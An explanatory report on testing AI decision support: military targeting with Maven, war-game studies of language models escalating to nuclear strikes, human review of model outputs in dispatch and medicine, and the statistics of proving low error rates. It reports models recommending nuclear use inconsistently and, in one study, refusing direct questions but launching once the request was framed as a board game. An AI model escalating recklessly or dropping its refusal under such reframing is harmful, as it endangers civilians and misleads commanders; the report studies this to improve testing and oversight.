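Sarah Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. They mainly argue that the usual tests of language models measure the wrong thing. Developers set most of their own safety standards, and the tests they use to decide whether to release a model don't cover military decision support or the laws of war. Most tests also take place in controlled, static conditions, whereas a tired officer in a headquarters may have to judge hundreds of outputs under orders to hurry.

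They instead want armed forces to test the model together with its data, the screen, the staff, the chain of command and the pace of work. Minab is a good argument for this, because a test of Claude alone would not have revealed that an analyst's note was in an unconnected system, or that staff expected Maven to do a check that Palantir didn't consider its job.

An exercise could test for this kind of failure. The organisers would add former bases that are now schools or clinics to a realistic target list, without telling the staff which sites they had added. The staff would use the software to work through the list at wartime speed, and the organisers would count how many of the added sites they approved. Repeating the exercise without the software would provide the missing comparison with unaided staff.

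The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing and training to limit failures and civilian harm, and senior officials must review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But Maven recommends targets to people who then order the strikes, so it is unclear whether the directive covers it. A 2024 White House memorandum calls for tests of AI in national security more broadly, but it lets agencies waive its safeguards if these would create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. A commander at the start of a war could easily claim that they would.

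The department has also lost many of the people who would do the testing. According to the Brennan Center, it halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing. The Los Angeles Times reports that Hegseth cut a number of civilian-protection teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Centcom's team went from ten people to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the Pentagon's annual report. Bloomberg's sources couldn't say whether a review by these teams would have saved the school, but the teams' work includes mapping where civilians are, and satellite images showed evidence of civilians in Minab.

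Even before these cuts, a paper reposted in June 2025 (The Republic of Agora, 2025) warned that the Pentagon lacked the tools to assure the accuracy of AI in the field and wasn't on course to develop them.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 did little to close this gap. The company refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and wanted to keep its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barring its products from defence work. Neither of Anthropic's bans would have stopped Claude from helping to rank targets for an officer to approve. Shoker and Dorsey argue that such bans are a low standard for this reason, and that states should have to prove their systems can comply with the law before using them.

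The dispute creates a new testing problem because, even if the Pentagon has good secret test results for Maven with Claude, it will need new ones for each model that replaces Claude. The Pentagon has agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to use their technology on classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would run in Maven.

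## Advice to commanders in crises and war games

Advice to commanders is harder to judge than the choice of a target. Investigators could establish that the building in Minab was a school and that its place on the target list was a mistake. But if a rival masses troops on a border, a commander might send reinforcements, wait or open talks. Experts may disagree about the best choice even after the crisis ends, because nobody sees where the other choices would have led.

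Testers check how readily a model escalates (recommends more forceful action), whether it gives the same advice when asked again, and how often it agrees with human players. None of these measures shows that the advice is good, because a model can be consistently reckless and human players can all make the same mistake.

### How a simulated crisis works

In a war game, players make decisions as leaders or military staff in an imagined conflict. Researchers can replace the players with language models. They write a scenario, such as a territorial dispute between two nuclear powers, and give each model a country to lead. Each turn, each model reads what has happened so far and picks from a list of actions that might range from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear attack. Software works out the consequences and starts the next turn.

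Each action has a severity score, so researchers can measure how far a game escalated. They repeat the game because the same model may choose differently each time. In some tests, researchers skip the game and ask the model a single question, which makes it easy to collect thousands of answers.

### The experiments of 2024

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, ran a war game with five models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that most of the models chose violent or nuclear actions only rarely. It adds that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer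 models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US-China conflict. Their responses agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues asked five models for advice in simulated crises and let them answer in their own words. The models' answers to the same crisis differed far more than rephrasing would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent. Answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, perhaps because such questions left fewer reasonable choices.

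All these models are now obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional countries loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. They then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. They chose from a list of 30 actions with hidden scores, from complete surrender (−95) to all-out nuclear war (1,000). Territory shifted towards the side with the higher-scoring action, and a large enough lead won the game. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5–15% risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the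 list, and the opponent couldn't tell that it was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Games in which it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of threatening cities | 64% | 36% | 29% |
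| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets short of all-out war, in 95% of games. That figure may be somewhat too high because it seems to count every action that scored 450 or more, including two that are threats to attack cities.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, in a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule turned into all-out war.

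No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. Its median highest action rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to cities and a final warning) with one. A tester who had tried it only without deadlines would have called it cautious. But the deadline scenarios also had different stories and stakes, so time pressure may not explain the whole change.

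### A larger test with single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is less realistic than a war game but larger in scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about nuclear crises and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team varied the country the model was advising and some of the wording, then gave every version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese systems.

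In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, and the combined share of threats and use ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and at least four agreed on 67%. The 43% figure makes the models look more erratic than they are, because a model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time will repeat it in all five runs only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). More worryingly, on 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others (42% for DeepSeek-V3.2). A commander who asked such a model once would have no sign that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

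Consistency didn't guarantee restraint, however. Gemini repeated itself most reliably and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers.

The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias. In a small sample of written explanations, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to the same scenarios, so they can't say whether experts would have varied their advice similarly.

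### How much of the escalation comes from the game

Payne's rules reward escalation. The side with the more severe action gains territory, so a concession tends to lose territory. Until someone uses a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counts as only 350 points, while a limited nuclear strike counts as 450. The models didn't see these numbers, but they saw the results of each turn. Some of the scenarios also encourage escalation, including one which states that failing to strike first means certain destruction.

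A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests that a model's goals affect whether it escalates. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis and let the models playing them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The countries avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told the model playing that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and can't say whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results.

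The models may also treat the exercise as a game to win. In Touchent (2026), *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part once the question became a move in a board game. The prompt told them that their leaders expected to win and that the enemy couldn't retaliate. Five models launched in most runs of every version, even when they were already winning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched 40% of the time with the prompt in English and never with the prompt in Japanese.

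Touchent then kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude had to reason. Claude launched in 93% of 30 runs when told to reason in English and 37% of 30 runs when told to reason in Japanese, a difference too large to be chance. The English rate was also more than twice the original 40%, although the only change was an instruction to write out its analysis in English.

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to compare the tests while keeping the model the same.

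| Test | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with deadline | every game |
| Jensen and colleagues, crisis scenarios | under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, board game | 93–100% of runs |

The rates of nuclear use differ partly because some are counted per game and others per choice. Payne's games contained about 31 choices each, and a game counts if even one of them is to use nuclear weapons. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include it. At 9% per choice, about 95% would. Even allowing for this difference, no single rate of nuclear use describes this model.

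The rules of the game don't fully explain how the models behaved. In one of Payne's scenarios, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns and never went beyond hinting that they were considering nuclear weapons. Claude and Gemini, playing the same scenario under the same rules, reached threats against cities within 16 turns. The list of options also seems to have had a limited effect on Jensen and colleagues' results. When the models were allowed to reject the whole list, they did so in 12 of 64 answers to crisis questions, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions.

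Escalation would still be a concern if explicit goals cause it, because a military staff that asks for advice normally states an objective and often a deadline. Models in these experiments escalated when they had one or both.

Human players escalate too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students given the same briefings and choices in four crisis exercises. In the three exercises with a second round, both the students and the models chose more severe actions the second time. The models matched the students' choices 25–54% of the time in the first round and 16–33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match 17–33% of the time, and by the second round the models were barely better than chance at matching the students. The students' choices weren't a standard for correct decisions,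 so the models' different advice could have been better or worse.

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show that models are more warlike than people. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, similarly object that games between models show how models behave, not how people would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but someone deciding whether to take a model's advice needs to know how the model behaves. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate because published writing on nuclear strategy dwells on threats and resolve, and because governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, which is plausible but untested. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs of a single model, varying whether it gets set goals and whether it gets a list of moves, which would at least test their own explanation.

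The best-supported finding is that the models' advice is unstable. This appeared in free-form answers in 2024 and, with different models, in multiple-choice answers in 2026. Differences between models also recur across studies. A staff that wanted to use such a model could at least ask it the same question several times, with the objective worded differently, and show the commander all the answers.

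### Tools that draft plans

A course of action is a plan that states which units should do what, and when, to reach an objective. Staffs usually prepare several for the commander to compare. COA-GPT, a research system, generates such plans within seconds from text or images describing the mission, according to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025).

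Unlike the question of whether to fight, some questions in a plan have right answers, such as whether a helicopter has enough fuel for its route. *IFPV* (2026) reports that when a model writes a plan in one step, the plan often includes actions that the units can't carry out and coordinates the units poorly. For example, a plan might send tanks across a bridge too weak to hold them, or have the infantry arrive an hour before its artillery support.

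IFPV divides planning among several model agents and tests each plan against a simulated enemy. Its developers report that this improved mission success by 19.4% and cut losses and other costs by 41.7%, compared with one-step planning by a model. The comparison didn't include a human staff, so it doesn't show that either method plans well enough for real use. A simulator also finds only the kinds of flaws its makers thought to include, so it will miss a weak bridge if no one has entered the bridge's load limit.

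These planning systems are research projects, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) is a proposed design. The closest confirmed operational use is Maven, though officials haven't said that its strike proposals come from a language model. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. A model could still write the assessment that a leader reads before deciding without breaking that commitment.

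## Whether people catch the model's mistakes

Seattle's fire department, most nuclear-armed states and the companies that sell dispatch software all give similar assurances that a person makes the final decision. The protection this provides depends on how often that person notices wrong outputs and how often they reject correct ones.

People have died because operators accepted wrong output from automated systems or rejected correct output. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame an error in an automated decision aid and an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane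 as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The joint error rate

The calculation for building engineers multiplied the errors made by the share that a checker misses. It left out correct outputs that the checker wrongly changes. With those included,

joint error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

where e is the model's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and w is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. For a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the results are:

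| Reviewer catches | No wrong overrides | Overrides 1% of correct outputs | Overrides 2% of correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of errors | 0.40% | 1.38% | 2.36% |
| 30% of errors | 1.40% | 2.38% | 3.36% |

Both reviewers reduce errors if they never override a correct output. But if the weaker reviewer overrides one correct output in 100, the error rate is higher than the model's 2% without review. Review reduces errors only if the rate of wrong overrides, w, is below e × c / (1 − e), which is 1.6% for the stronger reviewer and 0.6% for the weaker one. The limit gets stricter as models improve. With a model that is wrong 0.2% of the time, even the stronger reviewer must override fewer than 0.16% of its correct outputs.

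The formula counts all errors equally, so a dispatcher who overrides the software only by sending ambulances it didn't recommend may increase the total number of errors and still save lives.

### The Copenhagen alert trial

The best test of human review in emergency dispatch used Corti, the classifier that had outperformed dispatchers on recordings. Blomberg and colleagues ran it on live emergency calls in Copenhagen from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were supposed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

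The researchers randomised 5,242 calls, 2,581 to a visible alert and 2,661 to a hidden one. Most were false alarms. After excluding these and others, such as repeat calls and calls where someone had already started CPR, they had 654 confirmed cardiac arrests to compare.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
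| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Calls with CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences was statistically significant (P = 0.15 for recognition), but that doesn't prove the alerts were useless. A rough calculation from the counts gives a plausible range for their effect on recognition, from a loss of about 2 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Dispatchers missed 22 cardiac arrests even with the alert on their screens. At the other group's rate they would have missed about 30, so the alerts may have helped them recognize about eight more.

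False alarms are probably part of the explanation. Of the 2,581 alerts in the visible group, 2,122 (82%) did not lead to a confirmed arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to wait for their own evidence. Blomberg and colleagues want the software to have better specificity. They also think that they should have trained the dispatchers more, and that dispatchers need confidence in a system before they will follow it.

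The trial's design may also have hidden some of the benefit. The same dispatchers handled both groups of calls, so they may have learned from visible alerts what to listen for and then done better when the alert was hidden. The trial also included only arrests that the software had detected, which tend to be easier for people to recognise too. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so following every alert could have added at most 9.5 points.

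*Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Juul Grabmayr, Dicker and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 studies and found no other randomised trial on the subject. One trial in one city is limited evidence, and a classifier's single warning is quite different from a language model's summary. But the trial shows that a sensitive system can have little effect when a person has to act on its output.

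### Doctors who see a model's answer

Trials with doctors provide better evidence on language models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the answer and sources given by a system built on the open model Llama 4 Scout, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

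The published counts are detailed enough to work out the joint error rate:

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| Model wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The model was wrong 12.5% of the time. The physicians caught 34% of its errors but gave a wrong answer in 10.4% of the cases where it was right, so the joint error rate was 17.4%. They made 215 errors alone and 128 with the model, so the model helped them a lot. But the model alone made only 92 errors, so their review made its answers worse overall.

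In 48 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, the physician's first answer had been right. If the physicians had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, they would have made only 44 errors, or 6%. The cases were exam-style questions rather than real patients, so the exact rates won't apply to a clinic.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since revised) used more realistic cases, based on questions that general doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomised order, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4 or with any tool they liked. Physicians did better with AI than without it but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used the chat exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages on average, and they often left good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included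 everything GPT-5.4 suggested to them, the combined plans would have outscored both the plans they wrote and GPT-5.4's advice.

*AI Consilium* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other trials. In one by Goh and colleagues, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than those without it, but they took longer and didn't clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues also found that doctors did better when working with AI, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

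The evidence that a person and a model together can do better than either alone therefore comes mostly from calculations made after the event. The 2019 Copenhagen recordings allow another such calculation. A reviewer adds most when she makes different mistakes from the model, but the dispatchers recognised only ten cardiac arrests that the classifier missed, which raises the total from 772 to 782.

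### When members of the public ask

Patients usually know less than the model and have to decide alone what to tell it. In a 2026 study from Oxford, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. Some used one of three language models, and a control group did not. According to the summary in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised), people with a model were no better than the control group at choosing the right kind of care and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions. The models did well on the same task without the participants.

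Bean and colleagues found that people and models exchanged incomplete information, and that people had trouble using the models' suggestions, so e in the formula also depends on the user. If a man with chest pain doesn't mention that the pain spreads to his arm, the model's answer may be reasonable given what he typed but wrong about his condition. He is also unlikely to catch the error, because he doesn't know that the detail matters. The scenarios were simulated, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more or less fully.

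### Friend or foe

In a national security study, Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from the AI. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, so these rates measure the AI's influence rather than automation bias.

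Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the survey group about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't show that it does, and the survey group also took the test three years before the cadets did.

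The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadets, who then had no reason to change their answers. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and got AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which makes about 519 trials, close to the 516 the paper counts. The rates for following wrong advice would be too low for the same reason, since they would include trials in which the cadets had already given the AI's wrong answer.

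Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. This suggests some reviewers will use information about reliability if they get it. However, the experiments used a fictional AI and still pictures, so they provide little evidence about an officer who works through a list of targets for twelve hours.

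### What lowers the catch rate

A reviewer can catch far fewer errors when she doesn't have time to check everything. Suppose a system writes 300 call summaries per shift, and checking each one properly against the recording takes four minutes. In eight hours, a reviewer can check 120 of them, or 40%. If she catches 80% of the errors in those and approves the rest unread, her overall catch rate is 32%. The 20-second target reviews reported from Gaza would leave even less time for checking, although Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong.

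People find it harder to stay alert for rare errors. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day sees two errors a day from a model that is wrong 2% of the time, but only one every ten days if the error rate is 0.1%. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Reviewers can therefore miss a larger share of a more accurate model's errors, which cancels some of the improvement.

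A short run of correct answers may lead people to trust an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

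A language model can also cite sources in support of a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether the cited sources supported the model's answer. When the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support in the sources, and in 8 of 23 if they thought a source supported the model. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the sources.

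The effect of explanations is less clear. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 radiologists to different forms of advice from GPT-4, now an old model. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no advice, while a diagnosis alone or a list of five possibilities made no significant difference. Radiologists gave the model's wrong diagnosis in 63–80% of cases when it was at the top of the list, and in about 30% when it came with step-by-step reasoning.

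GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where the format didn't affect whether its answer was right, the reasoning gave no significant advantage. An explanation may therefore not help an organisation's staff find errors.

According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more to a model when its output is hard to verify. A dispatcher has this difficulty when they have only the summary of a call, or when the original text message is in Nepali and they can't read it.

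Dispatchers could catch fewer of the software's mistakes over the years if they lose practice. Juul Grabmayr and colleagues cite a Finnish study in which call-takers recognised cardiac arrests better if they had handled more than four in six years. If software takes over some of these calls, each dispatcher will hear fewer arrests and may become worse at noticing the ones the software misses. This is an inference, because the Finnish study didn't involve AI.

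Not every trial finds signs of deference. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a live trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care. It found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

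### How to make review work

The reviewer needs the source next to the output, in a form she can understand. For a call summary, each statement could link to the moment in the recording where the caller said it. Links don't reveal omissions, so she also needs the list of details that a summary must keep, and has to check the call for them. The physicians in Chanda's study had the sources in front of them and were asked to judge them, so showing the source alone isn't enough.

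Managers have to budget time for checking before they decide how much the system may produce. At four minutes each, 300 summaries take 20 hours to check, which would occupy two and a half reviewers for an eight-hour shift. A centre with only one reviewer should either produce fewer summaries or admit that most go out unchecked, because it would be false to report all 300 as "human-reviewed".

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the model's, at least in dangerous cases. The evidence that this order improves accuracy is thin, and in Everett's trial doctors benefited whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But a recorded first answer makes it possible to measure how often the model's answer corrects reviewers and how often it misleads them. Reviewers should also keep their own views out of the prompt. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful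 recommendations* (2026) warns that a model can present a doctor's suggestion as if it were an independent conclusion, so the doctor may mistake it for a second opinion.

Independent judgement adds little work in dispatch, where the dispatcher is listening to the caller anyway. It adds much more in an office that bought the model to avoid reading long documents, but that office could require it for the most serious cases and a random sample of the others.

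An organisation can plant errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025) describes a registered trial in which doctors are trained to evaluate a model's output and then receive advice containing deliberate mistakes. A dispatch centre could put 50 altered summaries among several thousand real ones. If the reviewers catch 15, their catch rate on that kind of error is about 30%. The planted set should include omissions as well as false statements, and the software must withdraw each planted summary before a crew can act on it. A separate audit of rejected outputs would show how many were correct, which is the other part of the joint error rate.

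Reviewers also need the authority to reject the model's outputs. A dispatcher who has to justify every rejection but no approval will learn to approve, and so will an officer whose commander counts targets per hour. They should also be allowed to slow the queue or switch the system off, since permission to reject single outputs doesn't help someone who has no time to read them.

Rejection counts provide a simple check on whether reviewers catch a model's errors. If a model is wrong in about 20 of every 1,000 outputs and the reviewer rejects only five, she has caught at most a quarter of its errors, even if every rejection was right.

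## How much testing a low error rate requires

To work out from a reviewer's rejections how many errors she missed, testers need to know how often the model is wrong. They can measure this by running the model on cases with known answers. The rarer the errors, the more cases they need, and the number quickly becomes very large.

### When no test fails

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the cases it will handle in use, and testers pick their cases at random from the same mix. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If it fails 1% of the time, it still has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. Passing all 100 therefore gives only about 63% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, as Process Excellence Network, a website on business processes, points out.

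Testers usually want 95% confidence. They choose n so that a model with failure rate p would have only a 5% chance of passing every test:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

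The table gives the exact numbers. Its last column assumes that a person takes four minutes to mark each answer, as in the earlier example of checking call summaries.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, no failures | Tests needed, one failure | Marking time, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 200 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 2,000 hours |
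| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 200,000 hours |

If a model fails one of 299 tests, the upper bound on its error rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%. To bring the bound back to 1%, testers need 473 tests in total with only that one failure, or 628 with two failures. They calculate these numbers by adding the chances of zero and one failures (or zero, one and two) and again setting the total to 5%. HBK's *cumulative binomial for test design and analysis* explains the method.

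Before they start, testers should decide how many tests to run and how many failures to allow. If a company runs the 299 tests on ten versions of a model, each of which fails 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes by luck. A test that allows no failures can also reject a good model. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 299 tests with no failures allowed, but a 92% chance of passing 473 tests with one failure allowed.

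These numbers hold only if testers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting that they found none. The better of the two fact-listing checkers for clinical notes caught only 36.9% of notes with omissions. If testers relied on such a checker and found no omissions in 299 summaries, the upper bound on the share of summaries with omissions would be about 2.7% instead of 1%.

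### Rare emergencies

In the Copenhagen recordings, about 0.85% of calls concerned a cardiac arrest. To show that a system misses fewer than 1% of arrests, testers need about 299 arrests without a miss. At Copenhagen's rate, that takes 299 / 0.0085, or about 35,000 calls.

A centre can save time by taking 299 cardiac arrest calls from its archive. The sample has to include arrests that dispatchers failed to recognise, so the centre should find the calls through hospital or ambulance records instead of its own dispatch codes. It also needs a separate sample of ordinary calls to measure false alarms.

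The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. If 2% of callers speak a particular language and cardiac arrests are as common as in Copenhagen, a centre would need about 1.8 million calls to collect 299 arrests among those callers. The central Ohio centre would take more than two and a half years to receive that many calls. For small language groups, a centre will therefore have to rely on simulated calls or accept a much looser bound on the error rate.

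A model can make no errors on a small test and still have a substantial error rate. In the urology study by Cai and colleagues, four of the models each missed none of 25 emergencies, which gives an upper bound of about 11% on each model's true miss rate.

Systems already in use produce far more cases. If 1% of the 220,000 calls that the Snohomish assistant has handled were emergencies, and a follow-up found that it had forwarded every one, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 0.14%.

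### Repeated versions of the same case

Versions of the same case tend to pass or fail together, so rewriting existing cases adds less evidence about the error rate than writing new ones. The ChatGPT Health study, for example, used 16 versions of each of its 60 cases.

Statisticians measure this with the within-case correlation, ρ, which is 0 if versions of the same case fail independently and 1 if they always pass or fail together. With N responses and m versions per case,

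effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 960 responses carry as much information as 960 / (1 + 15 × 0.5), or about 113, independent tests.

| Within-case correlation | Independent tests that 960 responses are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 960 |
| 0.1 | 384 |
| 0.5 | 113 |
| 1 | 60 |

The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and testers should estimate the real value from their own results. If a model passed all 960 tests, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure rate at about 3%, because the tests count as only 113 independent ones. Treating all 960 as independent would give a misleadingly low bound of about 0.3%.

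Adding more versions of each case doesn't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, 60 cases can never be worth more than 120 independent tests, however many versions the testers write. If they used 240 cases in four versions each, they would still have 960 responses to mark, but these would be worth 384 independent tests. Versions are useful for finding out whether a detail, such as a relative playing down the symptoms, changes the answer.

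The same problem affects Jensen and colleagues' test of nuclear advice. Each model gave about 47,500 answers, but to only 151 scenarios. The test can measure a model's answers to those scenarios very precisely, but it is much less precise about how the model would answer a new one.

### What testing alone cannot show

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that is allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testing a single copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

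Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, found an exception. If a program receives only one input a month in use, and testers can run ten a second, testing to the same requirement takes about 16 days. A language model can also answer test cases faster than it receives real ones, but testers must still check whether each answer is right. Checking a call summary usually requires a person, which is why the marking times in the first table grow so fast.

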